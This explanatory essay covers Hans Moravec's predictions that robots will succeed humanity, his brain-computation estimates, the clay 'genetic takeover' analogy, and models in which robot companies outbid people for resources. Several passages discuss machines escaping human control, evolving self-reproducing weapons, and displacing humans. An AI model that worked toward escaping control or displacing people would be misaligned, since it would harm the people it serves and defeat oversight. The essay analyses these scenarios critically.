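# Hans Moravec on robots as humanity's successors and Darwinian competition among machine minds

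## Who Moravec was and what his two books forecast

Hans Moravec is a roboticist who spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University, building robots that navigate on their own. Outside robotics, he is known for two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999). In them he predicted that machines would match human intelligence within about fifty years, then surpass it and succeed biological humans. He called these machines "mind children" because he saw them as humanity's cultural rather than genetic offspring. He thought people should accept that the machines will outlive them, as parents accept that their children will.

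Moravec was born in Kautzen, Austria, in 1948 and grew up in Montreal. According to his curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*, he built his first robot at the age of ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. In the 1970s he was a doctoral student at Stanford under John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and worked on the Stanford Cart, a wheeled platform that carried a television camera and was steered by a mainframe computer over radio. By 1980 the Cart could cross a cluttered room without hitting things, though it needed about five hours to cover 30 metres. Moravec moved to Carnegie Mellon that year, ran its Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2005, and in 2003 co-founded Seegrid, a company that makes vision-guided industrial vehicles.

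Those five hours explain much about the forecasts. Moravec had watched a computer work slowly at something any insect does instantly, and he concluded that AI lacked computing power. McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), a short memoir of his own predictions, Moravec recalled McCarthy's joke that the missing breakthroughs would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

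### The books and the essays behind them

Most of the ideas in the books first appeared in essays. Moravec first wrote up his case about computing power in 1974. He wrote *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* in 1976, revised it in 1978, and published it in 1979 in the science fiction magazine *Analog*. It already contains the core of the later argument: machines cost less to make and maintain than people, the societies that expand fastest come to dominate, robots suit space better than human colonists do, and a surgeon might move a human mind piece by piece from a brain into a computer.

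*Mind Children* builds up to these ideas with a longer technical account of the history of robots and the growth of computing power. Its central claim is that culture, which is stored outside our genes in libraries and computers, is becoming able to continue without us. Moravec wrote that once machines handle their own upkeep, reproduction and improvement, "the new genetic takeover will be complete". The later chapters are more speculative. A reader's review on LibraryThing mentions digital wildlife that reproduces sexually and a robot version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

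Between the two books, Moravec developed the intermediate part of his forecast. *The Universal Robot* (1991) set out four stages of robot development. "Pigs in Cyberspace" (1992) dealt with rivalry among minds living in computing hardware. *The Age of Robots* (1993) added fully automated companies, whose taxes would fund a long retirement for humanity, and the "Exes", his word for former humans and former companies that have left Earth and its laws.

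*Robot*, published in November 1998 but dated 1999, sets out Moravec's forecast in sequence. He starts from the claim that technical change has stretched people close to their limit, and that automation could let them return to something like the village life that suits their instincts. He then reviews the state of robotics, estimates the computing power a human mind needs, and describes the four robot generations. In the fifth chapter he plans humanity's retirement, with "tame" machines supporting people for a while. In the last two chapters he describes "wild" machines spreading into space and turning what they find into thinking matter.

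The mathematician James Case was unsure what to make of the book when he reviewed it for an applied mathematics newsletter. In *Progress in Robotics* (Case 2000), he found little in the record of AI to support so large a thesis, and thought the early chapters on work were far more interesting than the late ones on exotic matter. He wrote that people need not believe robots will write sonnets to expect that unmanned factories will leave most people unemployable.

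### Three meanings of "evolution"

Moravec used the word "evolution" for three processes, and only one of them is natural selection in the biologist's sense.

Natural selection is the change that occurs in a population when its members vary, when they pass on their traits at least in part to their successors, and when those traits affect how long they last or how many successors they leave. Suppose one automated factory builds a copy of itself every year and another every two years, and their copies do the same. After ten years the first line has 1,024 factories and the second has 32, although nobody chose that outcome. If the copies did not inherit their parents' speed, the advantage would disappear. Biologists use the word "fitness" for the tendency to contribute to later populations. High fitness does not imply merit, since the faster factory may make nothing anyone wants.

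When Moravec wrote that robotics was "re-evolving" mind, he meant that engineers were adding abilities to machines in roughly the order in which animals had acquired them. Only the order resembles biological evolution, because people choose which abilities to add, for their own purposes, and the robots have no offspring.

Moravec also used "evolution" for the shift from genes to culture as the main means of inheritance. In the 1978 essay he called cultural and genetic evolution "essentially the same" process, because both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine successes. This comparison is too quick, because an engineer who discards a bad design, unlike a gene pool, has an aim and can look ahead.

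Finally, selection could act among the machines themselves, once they own resources, compete for them and pass on their designs. In this case all three conditions could hold literally. Moravec thought they would continue to hold even for machines that rebuild themselves at will, writing in 1993 that "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter".

Evidence for one of these processes is not evidence for the others. For example, a robotics industry could follow the animal sequence exactly, from lizard to monkey, while every robot still obeyed its owner.

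### The brain measured in retinas

To predict when human-level machines would arrive, Moravec needed to know how much computing a brain does. He used the retina, the one piece of nervous tissue whose job he thought he understood, and estimated how much computing a machine would need to do the same job. The clearest version of this estimate is in his December 1999 *Scientific American* article, *Rise of the Robots*.

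A thin layer of circuitry in the retina detects edges and motion in about a million small regions of the image, roughly ten times a second. From long experience of robot vision, Moravec knew that one such detection costs an efficient program at least 100 instructions. The rest is multiplication, in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

- 1,000,000 regions × 10 detections a second × 100 instructions = 1,000 MIPS for the retina
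- 1,500 grams of brain ÷ 0.02 grams of retinal circuitry = 75,000
- 75,000 × 1,000 MIPS = 75 million MIPS, which he rounded to 100 million, or 100 trillion instructions a second

*Mind Children* had put the brain's computing power at 10 trillion operations a second, a tenth of the figure in *Robot*. Moravec used the same value for the retina in both books, but in *Mind Children* he scaled it up by counting neurons, which makes the brain equivalent to about ten thousand retinas. In *Robot* he scaled it by volume, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. An older estimate, from the mid-1970s, counted switching events in neurons and came to about one trillion operations a second, a tenth of the *Mind Children* figure.

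How far can anyone trust it? When Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, presented the estimate to a journal, the editors invited replies. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist writing beside the economist Robin Hanson in the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), pointed out that the retina is a flat, highly optimised and rather uniform structure, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Counting signals between columns of cortical cells, he reached 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. (Sandberg also preferred neuron counts to volume and said this too made Moravec's number look small. By the retina method it does the reverse, since fewer retinas make a smaller brain.)

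Moravec answered that evolution can build two small neurons or one large one with the same resources, so it should maximise useful computation per unit of volume. He admitted that his estimate would be too high if the retina was unusually refined, and too low if the retina was limited by the need to be transparent. He said that the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it", and he no longer thought much of counting signals.

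Moravec had one outside check on his estimate of the brain's computing power, and it is weak. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions per position, so matching Deep Blue would take some 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the match as support. But nobody had measured the fraction Kasparov used, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, a third would have sounded plausible too.

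The estimate is best read as a rough guess that could be too high or too low by a factor of a hundred or more. Even so, a hundredfold error would move the forecast date by less than seven years if the computing power that a given sum buys doubled every year, as Moravec believed it did in the 1990s.

A bigger assumption is that hardware sets the pace of AI progress. Moravec argued that AI had stood still from 1960 to 1990 because the typical AI program still had only about 1 MIPS to run on, while computing in general grew a hundred thousandfold. As funds shrank, laboratories had bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Hanson asked whose computer mattered. If it was the typical researcher's, he argued, the field could speed up by firing nearly everyone and giving the rest supercomputers. Moravec replied with a small model in which a thousand researchers on ordinary workstations get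 human-level hardware in year 20, and ten researchers with large machines get it in year 14. He doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time, in effect conceding that hardware is not the only limit.

Hanson's other, more serious objection was that faster computers would not supply the encoded knowledge that some problems seemed to lack. Faster computers had improved chess, vision and speech recognition, but many researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to need so much computing power. Moravec answered that human common sense requires enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge. The AI of the 2020s mostly supports his view, though in a way neither man described. With enough computing power, programs could learn from vast amounts of text what earlier researchers had tried to type in by hand.

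### Four generations of robots

Moravec was struck early on by how badly people judge which tasks are difficult. By 1965, computers could prove theorems in logic and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. A few years later, the best programs for robot arms still took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He explained this gap, now widely known as Moravec's paradox, by how long ago the skills evolved. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain do it superbly. Abstract reasoning may be less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it.

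Moravec proposed building minds from the bottom up, in the order nature did. He would start with the universal robot, a mass-produced, general-purpose machine that would do for physical work what the personal computer does for information. He gave a timetable in 1993 and revised its processing power figures in 1999.

| Generation | Dates (1993) | MIPS (1993) | Comparison (1993) | New ability | MIPS (1999) |
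|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | General perception, handling and movement | 5,000 |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning on the job | 100,000 |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Rehearsal in a simulated world | 5,000,000 |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reasoning | 100,000,000 |

The first generation follows its program rigidly. In Moravec's example from 1991, a robot chopping beef in a cramped kitchen bangs its elbow and keeps banging it until the owner moves the job elsewhere or gets new software.

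A second-generation program includes alternatives at each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, and gives each a numerical weight. Separate routines detect trouble and success. A collision lowers the weights of the choices that led to it, and efficient work raises the weights of the choices behind it, so a robot that keeps having collisions when it chops with one hand eventually switches to the other.

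The third-generation robot practices a task many times in a working model of the kitchen, the beef and its own arms, and adjusts its weights as if the simulated collisions had been real. It can also replay the previous day's work with variations, or watch a person do a task and work out how to copy it.

Fourth-generation robots add a reasoning program to the simulator. If someone tells this robot that the water is running in the bathtub, it adds flowing water to its model, simulates the tub overflowing a few minutes later, and goes to turn off the tap, all without being given a rule about bathtubs. Moravec expected the conventional AI industry to have made reasoning programs "quite superhuman" by then. He thought they lacked tidy information about the physical world, which the robots' simulators would provide.

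The numbers in the 1993 timetable are not quite consistent. Three million MIPS is 3 trillion instructions a second, less than a third of the 10 trillion that the same essay assigns to a human brain. The 1999 figures remove the inconsistency, but the higher brain estimate also changed the animal comparisons. Moravec equated a thousand MIPS with a reptile in 1993, but with the mind of a guppy in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000).

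That essay also compares the evolution of nervous systems with the development of computers. Worms with a few hundred neurons lived some 570 million years ago, and computers with a few hundred bits of memory appeared around 1940. Early fish had perhaps 100,000 neurons 470 million years ago, and computers had 100,000 bits by 1955. Continuing this way, Moravec found that large computers gained about as much capacity in a decade as large nervous systems had gained in a hundred million years, a ratio of ten million to one. He conceded that matching one bit to one neuron was arbitrary, though this choice does not affect the relative growth rates. The comparison covers only storage, however, so a computer with as many bits as a salamander has neurons would not necessarily behave like one.

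### How the dates moved

Moravec's first forecasts were far too early. In the 1978 essay he calculated that the human visual system had 1.6 million times the computing power of his laboratory's PDP-10, and a separate count of neurons gave a similar figure. A machine somewhat weaker than the PDP-10 then cost about $1,000, so matching a human would take a million of them, or a billion dollars. He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that, which would bring the cost of human-equivalent hardware down to a million dollars by the late 1980s. He also assumed that software would keep up, so that machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear within the same ten years and would reach the price of a pocket calculator fifteen years after that.

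That did not happen, and he changed the forecast. By his 2004 account, *Mind Children* predicted that a $10,000 computer would perform 10 trillion operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. The 1993 essay predicts human-class robots between 2030 and 2040. In the text of the 1999 article, Moravec gives 2040, still within that range, for a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities. He expects robots to surpass people "well before 2050", although the article's heading has machines only starting to rival human intelligence by 2050.

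Moravec's forecast date moved later about as fast as time passed until the mid-1980s, a common complaint about AI forecasts, and then stayed roughly fixed. Between the two books he made the target a hundred times harder, with ten times the computing power at a tenth of the price, but his hardware date was still about 2030 because computers had begun to improve faster. His hardware forecast was close. Consumer graphics cards passed 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second in the first half of the 2020s, although he was counting general-purpose instructions, which are not equivalent.

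### The order in which abilities arrived

Moravec expected small robot vacuum cleaners that learn their way around a home and return to a dock to recharge and empty themselves, and these are now common. He thought they would lead by about 2010 to person-sized machines that could do almost any simple chore. In 2026, robots that versatile are still not common in homes. Meanwhile, AI systems without bodies prove theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove, and complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

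Moravec partly foresaw this. In the 1998 paper he imagined human abilities as a landscape and computing power as a rising flood. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks that flood last. Mathematics and manual work have followed that order. Machines managed social interaction sooner than he expected, at least the part that consists of talking.

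His sequence of four robot generations has matched events less well. He expected robots to understand language only in the last generation, and to get everyday common sense mainly from simulators tuned by robots that had dealt with real kitchens and bathtubs. He conceded that a program working from words alone might handle an overflowing bathtub if someone supplied the right statement about it, but a few general principles in a simulator could replace any number of such statements. He told Hanson that McCarthy and other pioneers had made "a giant mistake" in trying to draw intelligence from the conscious surface of thought. Yet the systems of the 2020s learned largely from text, which is about as close to that surface as data can get, and they acquired much of the common sense he had assigned to robots. His bottom-up approach may still prove right for manual skills, but it was not the only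 way to achieve reasoning.

This reversal affects the rest of his argument more than a missed date does. The takeover in *Mind Children* requires machines that maintain and reproduce themselves without help, and in the four-generation plan they have capable hands well before they can reason like people. Moravec did not plan for a period in which machines outperform people at much intellectual work but still need them to build the factories and repair the power lines.

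## How culture and machines could take over evolution from genes

Moravec took the phrase "genetic takeover" from Graham Cairns-Smith, a chemist at the University of Glasgow. Cairns-Smith had an unusual theory that the earliest organisms inherited their traits through crystals of clay, and that DNA arose within this clay life and eventually replaced it. Moravec believed that a second takeover had begun, in which culture and machines would replace DNA.

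### Clay before DNA

The theory starts from a puzzle. DNA and its chemical relative RNA are hard to make without the machinery of a living cell, but that machinery is a product of evolution, and evolution needs something that carries heredity. Cairns-Smith looked for a simpler carrier that could form by itself, and settled on minerals. The account runs roughly as follows:

1. Clay crystals grow in water, layer upon layer. The layers can stack in any order, and in an interview for *Life's Crystal Code* Cairns-Smith compared that order to the sequence of base pairs in DNA, since both can hold information.
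2. New layers repeat the pattern of the old ones. When a crystal breaks, each piece goes on growing with its own pattern, flaws included.
3. Some patterns spread better than others. A crystal that is too loose washes away, for example, and one that is too dense blocks the flow of water that feeds it.
4. Organic molecules form on the crystals' surfaces, and some of them help the crystals to grow or hold together.
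5. Among these molecules are some that resemble the units of DNA, useful at first perhaps only as building material. In time they form chains that copy themselves, and the organism has two sets of genes, one mineral and one organic.
6. The organic genes can direct the making of proteins, which are far more versatile than anything the crystals produce. Organisms come to depend on the organic genes alone, and the clay drops out.

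The clay and organic genes share no code, and nothing copies the clay's pattern into the new molecules, so the organic genes have to acquire their information from scratch. *Genetic Takeover*, an essay on Tim Tyler's website about the origin of life, compares the clay to a booster rocket, which lifts a spacecraft to a height it could not reach alone and then falls away.

The evidence for clay genes is poor. In Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a collection of what other scientists wrote about the theory, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry grant that clay crystals multiply. But crystals have heredity only if their particular flaws reappear in the pieces that grow from them, and nobody had convincingly shown that. According to *Setting the geological scene for the origin of life*, a 2023 review, one later set of results appeared to support Cairns-Smith but could not be replicated.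 Clay does seem to be good at helping RNA form. *Clays and the Origin of Life*, a 2022 review, describes experiments in which a common clay, montmorillonite, linked RNA units into chains of up to about 50. It is therefore plausible that clay helped the first genes form, but this is a much weaker claim than that clay was the first gene.

Moravec's argument could still hold without clay genes, but it would have no precedent. Many biologists think that RNA carried heredity before DNA did. That would be a change of carrier, but a small one, because the two molecules use nearly the same alphabet and an enzyme can copy one into the other. Nobody has yet found a case in which an unrelated carrier that had to start from nothing replaced an existing one.

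### Moravec's parallel

Both men spoke in September 1987 at the first workshop on artificial life, the study of man-made systems that behave like living ones. Christopher Langton organised it at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, and about 160 people came. The New York Times' *Artificial Life* (1987) mentions videotapes of robots crossing a room as slowly as Moravec's Stanford Cart, which was presumably one of the robots shown. Yaeger (1987), in *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos, NM*, found Moravec's talk "distinctly nervous, but quite humorous", though a joke about symbiotic flint arrowheads got no laughs. Moravec predicted human-level machine intelligence in 20 to 50 years, depending on whether it was to run on a supercomputer or a Macintosh. The talk appeared in the workshop's proceedings in 1989 as *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway*.

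Tyler's essay credits Moravec with first suggesting a modern takeover. That is right about the idea, since Moravec's 1978 essay already predicted that a descendant of "our culture, but not our genes" would inherit the universe. But the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins had applied Cairns-Smith's word "takeover" to culture in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), a year before the workshop, and expected computers to lead the takeover.

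*After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from *Mind Children*, gives the most complete short account of the parallel. DNA built nervous systems that could learn. Learning is a faster kind of evolution, because an animal can try out a new behaviour without growing a new body. Once animals could show or tell each other what they had learned, that knowledge outlived the individual, and foresight then allowed people to reject bad ideas without trying them. Writing, printing and computers sped the process up further. In this parallel, genes take the place of the clay, and culture is the useful by-product that could eventually do without them.

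As an argument, it needs four premises:

1. People copy culture faithfully enough for it to evolve.
2. Culture can change in directions that genes do not control.
3. Machines will be able to do everything for which culture now needs people.
4. Where machines can do without people, they will displace them.

If all four premises are true, machines will replace DNA as the main carrier of heredity. The fourth depends on Moravec's claims about cost and competition and does not follow from the other three. Horses, for example, can feed themselves and breed without human help, yet people have kept them for thousands of years.

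### Whether people copy culture well enough

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's test for clay, whether particular variations reappear in the copies, also applies to culture. For most of history, cultural variations were copied poorly. Tyler's essay gives the example of birdsong, which young birds learn from their parents but which probably changes beyond recognition within a few generations. Writing made copying far more accurate, and digital copying is close to perfect. A computer file can go through a million successive copies without losing a letter, which makes digital copying more accurate than DNA replication.

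Files hold only part of a culture, however. In the 2000s the United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records in the 1980s and most of the people who knew the process had left. When engineers finally restarted production, the material came out wrong because the old process had relied on an impurity whose importance nobody had recognised. Much industrial knowledge likewise consists of working habits that people could not fully write down.

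Robots would strengthen Moravec's case because know-how that now survives only through long apprenticeship could be stored in a file and copied. An apprentice welder has to learn the trade from the beginning, but once one robot has learned to weld, its maker can copy the skill to every robot of the same design.

MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life* raises another objection. It agrees with Moravec that cultural evolution has replaced biological evolution as the driving force of change, but denies that cultural evolution is Darwinian, because ideas spread sideways between cultures more than they descend from parents to children. Ideas do spread this way, but that is a weak reason to deny that selection acts on them. Bacteria also pass genes sideways, including genes for antibiotic resistance, and natural selection still acts on them. The first premise is sound for anything people can write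 down completely, and less sound for everything else.

### Whether genes keep culture on a leash

The biologist Edward O. Wilson wrote in 1978 that genes hold culture on a leash, meaning that culture can change, but only within limits set by genes. He and the physicist Charles Lumsden developed this idea into a theory in *Genes, Mind, and Culture* (1981). They argued that genes influence how the brain develops, so people find some things easier to learn than others and prefer some customs to others. A custom that seriously reduced its followers' chances of leaving descendants would tend to die out with them, and over many generations, genes that made people resist such customs would become more common.

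Falling birth rates are the obvious counterexample to Lumsden and Wilson's claim that genes hold culture on a leash. Contraception, schooling and paid work have brought births below the replacement level in most rich countries, which directly conflicts with genetic fitness. Lumsden and Wilson could answer that natural selection has not had time to respond. If a desire for large families is partly heritable, it will spread because the people who have it will have more children. But that could take centuries, and the culture will have changed many times by then.

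Moravec wrote in *Figure from ROBOT* (1998), a caption to pictures of an African village and Manhattan, that modern life evolved "much too fast for our biology to have kept up". He thought technical change puts a strain on people, which slightly supports each side of the argument, since people built Manhattan despite their genes, but their genes still affect how they feel about living there.

Recent work on human evolution gives the second premise some support, though it concerns people rather than robots. Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood at the University of Maine propose that people are in the middle of a long shift in inheritance from DNA to culture. Waring's main reason, given in the university's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, is that culture solves problems much faster than genetic evolution does. Their preprint compares the shift to the origin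 of multicellular life, and they acknowledge that researchers disagree about how far it has gone. In their theory, people remain part of the larger whole, as cells remain part of a body, whereas Moravec expected people to become unnecessary.

The human brain is the tighter constraint. In *Artificial Life* (1990), J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, point out that culture can only change so much while biology stays the same, because people can absorb only a small part of the information their culture produces. They say people increasingly hand the excess to computers, which began as passive memories and are becoming active.

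The second premise therefore depends on the third. As long as ideas need human minds to survive, an idea that nobody can understor cares about will disappear, and genes influence both what people can understand and what they care about. This constraint disappears only when machines can learn, use and pass on culture among themselves, and even then the first such machines would start with knowledge and aims that came from people.

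### What machines would have to do without people

*Mind Children* argues that machines could take over completely only if they could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Reproduction is the easiest of these abilities to mistake for all three. Computer viruses have copied themselves since the 1980s, and in 1988 one stopped computing at many American universities and laboratories. But Farmer and Belin did not count viruses as self-sufficient. Viruses run on computers that people build and power, and those of the time improved only when programmers rewrote them, since random changes almost always broke the program.

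Physical machines face the same difficulty. When the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could build a copy of itself, he gave it an environment full of spare parts. A NASA study from around 1980 designed a factory for the Moon that would mine aluminium, make copies of itself and launch metal into orbit. Farmer and Belin report its estimate that 100 metric tons of starting equipment would be enough. But its designers still expected to send some light, hard-to-make parts, such as microchips and bearings, from Earth, so the factory would have depended on human industry.

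Tyler's *takeover types* suggests that a genetic takeover can happen across an ecosystem as well as inside one organism, and Moravec's version makes most sense in that form. Each machine would not have to make everything it needs, just as cows cannot live on sunlight and rely on plants to capture it. The question is then whether all the machines together need anything from people.

Machines still depend on human labor to reproduce. The Japanese company Fanuc comes close to having robots build robots from start to finish. It has long used its robots to assemble more robots, on lines that can run unattended for days, but it buys metal, electricity and chips from industries that still employ many people in 2026.

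| Link | What machines already do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Mines | Driverless trucks and trains haul ore at some large sites | Exploration, blasting and most repairs |
| Power | Software balances supply and demand | Building plants, mending lines and restarting a grid after a blackout |
| Chip plants | Overhead carriers move silicon wafers between tools | Building, installing and repairing the tools |
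| Robot assembly | Robots weld, paint and fit many parts | Wiring, setting up new lines and fixing unusual faults |
| Design and software | AI systems write and test much of the code | Deciding what to build and testing it in the real world |

If everyone stopped work tomorrow, most power grids would probably fail within days, and the robot factory would stop with them. By Moravec's standard, the takeover is therefore far from complete, even though machines do most of the work at several points in the chain. The percentage of tasks that machines can do would be a misleading measure, because one missing part can stop everything else.

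Movement along the chain can also reverse. Farmer and Belin's example of machines making machines was the Macintosh, which they said came out of its factories "with virtually no human intervention". Apple closed its automated factory in California in 1992. Its products later came from Asian factories with hundreds of thousands of workers, who did much of the assembly by hand because manual work was cheaper and easier to change. No company has much reason to automate the whole loop of machines making machines, since it can usually buy a part for less than it would cost to automate the supplier. The whole loop could still become automated without anyone planning it, if each supplier automated its own work for its own reasons.

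Machines that could do without people might still be under human control. They could run every mine and power station while following their owners' instructions. Machines that had escaped control, on the other hand, might go on paying people to repair power lines for years. Moravec's condition concerns what carries heredity, and it gives no date for when people would lose control.

### What of ours would survive

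Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish whether anything people value would last. The clay story is not encouraging. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Dawkins wrote that if DNA had taken over the bodies of earlier replicators, they were "utterly destroyed", with no trace of them in modern life.

Tyler's essay argues that this view is too gloomy. A takeover happens one part at a time, and each new part has to do the job of the part it replaces. The new genes may therefore end up encoding many of the same solutions as the old ones, even though nothing translated the old code into the new one. But only solutions that the new organisms could use would survive, so a machine society might keep human metallurgy and accounting but not lullabies.

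Moravec wrote in 1978 that the machine society could take along everything people consider important, including the information in our minds and genes, and that "for its own benefit" it probably should. Whole human communities might then live again if the occasion arose. *After Life* proposes adding the minds of dolphins, elephants, whales and perhaps giant squid to the common store, while the simplest organisms might contribute little more than their DNA. Moravec thought data banks spread through space would be safer than the present arrangement, in which genes and ideas are lost whenever a species or a person dies.

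Machines could easily store human genomes. Moravec put the information in one person's DNA at about a billion bits, so the genomes of eight billion people would take up about a billion gigabytes, which the largest data centres of the 2020s can hold. But if a machine society kept the human genome on file and never made a human from it, it would preserve only a record of an extinct species. Making and supporting living people would take far more resources than keeping the file, and "probably should" is a weak reason to expect machines to do it.

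Even the minds Moravec wanted to transfer into computers would not stay whole. In *After Life*, they trade memories and skills until each person remembers mostly other people's experiences, and fragments of their minds combine and separate like "mere ripples on the rapids". Moravec found this attractive, but it offers less to someone who hopes to survive as one particular person.

### A disaster or a triumph

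Some people at Los Alamos did not share Moravec's enthusiasm. The biochemist Hyman Hartman complained to The New York Times about a "computers are the next form of life, so let's get on with it" school of thought, and Farmer and others called the prospects frightening.

Three years later, Farmer and Belin made a forecast similar to Moravec's, using *Mind Children* for part of their argument about computing power. They thought that within fifty to a hundred years people would create organisms that reproduce and evolve. These would change far faster than natural organisms because they could deliberately redesign their offspring. As an example, Farmer and Belin imagine a giraffe that genetically engineers its young to have longer necks.

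But Farmer and Belin thought artificial organisms could become "the ugliest terrestrial disaster, or the most beautiful creation of humanity", depending largely on who built them and for what. They feared military uses most, and illustrated the danger with Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which rival powers put weapons into orbit, give them more and more autonomy, and make them self-reproducing because material is expensive to launch. The weapons evolve into a hostile ring around the planet that neither side controls. Farmer and Belin wanted treaties to suppress such weapons before anyone built them, because it might be too late to change course afterward.

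Like Moravec, they were unwilling to reject artificial successors outright, and thought that doing so without deeper consideration showed "a shallow anthropocentrism". Their reasoning is somewhat strained, because they held that economic pressure makes artificial life unavoidable but expected governments to resist military pressure for its worst forms. These views are compatible if treaties can change which machines come first without stopping them altogether. They also gave early choices more weight than Moravec usually did, because people will shape the first machines' "innate drives" and may not be able to revise them once the machines can reproduce without help.

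## Competition between robot companies and the price of human survival

Moravec argued in *Robot* that machines able to manage without people would not leave them alone, at least in a completely free market. Companies run by robots would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, "incidentally driving their price beyond human reach". People who could no longer afford the necessities of life would die out. The computer scientist Bill Joy quoted the passage as a warning in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000).

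The harm to people would be incidental. A robot company that bids for a field to cover it with solar panels is trying to outbid another robot company, not to deprive the family that used to eat from the field. Even if every company obeyed the law, honoured its contracts and bore people no ill will, the family would still go hungry.

### A robot's keep and a person's

Suppose a robot can do a day's work on 2 units of resources, where a unit is a fixed bundle of energy, materials and land. The 2 units cover its power, its repairs and a share of the resources used to build it. A person who does the same work needs 10 units a day to live. At first robots are rare and a day's work pays 20 units, so the person can live comfortably.

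At that rate a company makes a profit of 18 units a day on each robot, so it and its competitors build more. The new robots increase the supply of work and use up more resources, so a day's work buys fewer and fewer units. When pay falls to 9 units, the person can no longer cover their upkeep, but a robot still makes a profit of 7, so the companies keep building. They have no reason to stop until pay is close to 2 units, a fifth of the person's upkeep.

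Skill does not help much. Someone twice as productive as the robot earns 4 units, and would need five times the robot's output to break even. Cheaper goods also help less than one might expect. When work becomes cheap, so does anything that consists mostly of work, such as software or legal advice. But the 10 units a person needs are farmland, fuel and somewhere to sleep, which the robot companies are also bidding for.

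The example assumes that companies can build robots without limit, that the robots can do everything the person can, and that the person has nothing to sell except work. No economy has yet met these conditions, and average wages have risen through two centuries of automation. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, acknowledges this rise but argues that machines able to do all human work could end it.

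In Moravec's 1993 version of the story, prices fall instead of rising. Almost everyone ends up working to amuse everyone else while robots grow the food and make the goods. The amusers can buy food only because some of their customers still work in farms and factories and spend their wages on amusement. As those customers lose their jobs, the amusers lose that income. The price of food and goods collapses, but people cannot pay even the lower price, and the robots fill warehouses with essentials nobody can buy. Moravec rightly called this extreme "ridiculous", since a company would stop making what it could not sell. The 1999 version is more convincing because the robot companies can use the resources to sell to each other instead.

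### Why gains from trade do not add up to a living wage

An economist might object that people would always have something to trade. David Ricardo argued in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, provided each specialises in what it can make while giving up the least of other goods. This principle, called comparative advantage, also applies to people and robots.

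Suppose that in a day a robot can make 10 machine parts or give 5 haircuts, while a person can make 1 part or give 2 haircuts. The robot is better at both, but it gives up 2 parts for each haircut, while the person gives up only half a part. The person should therefore cut hair and buy parts.

A day of robot labor costs 2 units of resources, so competition pushes the price of a part towards 0.2 units and the price of a haircut towards 0.4. The person could earn 0.2 units a day making parts, or 0.8 units cutting hair. Following their comparative advantage and cutting hair would quadruple the person's income, but they would still earn only 8% of what they need to stay alive.

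A reader commenting on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the point well: comparative advantage tells you who should do which task, "not what anyone gets paid". On LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, another commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* noticed a further difference from the textbook case. Ricardo's example was England trading cloth for Portuguese wine, and England could not manufacture more Portuguese. A company that finds haircuts profitable can build another barber. (The reply was that robots need materials and so cannot multiply as fast as software. That is true, but it affects how soon pay falls more than how far.)

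A family with its own land can turn down a bad bargain and grow its own food, so trade can only make it better off. A tenant who refuses to sell haircuts at 0.4 units has no land to fall back on and no income to pay the rent, which rises with every bid from a robot company.

*On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people to horses, which still have jobs in sport and leisure, though far fewer than before the car. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. No law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

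### Who receives the higher prices

Moravec's market argument has a large gap, because if robot companies bid up the price of land, its owners receive the money. In the free market he described, people who own nothing would therefore starve, while people who own land, mines or power stations would become rich. The market would wipe out humanity only if people had already lost their property or lost it later.

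Moravec wrote in 1993 that companies can replace their workers, but under existing law "owners remain unless they sell out". He compared the result to a feudal society in which robots are the serfs and a class of commoners makes its living by serving the gentry.

Demand for human company would support some of those commoners. People pay to watch human athletes even though machines are faster, and some prefer a café with a person behind the counter to a coffee machine. A landowner who likes having a human barber might pay 10 units for a haircut that a robot sells for 0.4. The number of barbers who can live this way depends on how many owners there are, how rich they are and how much they care about having a human barber, so the barbers' income ultimately comes from ownership too.

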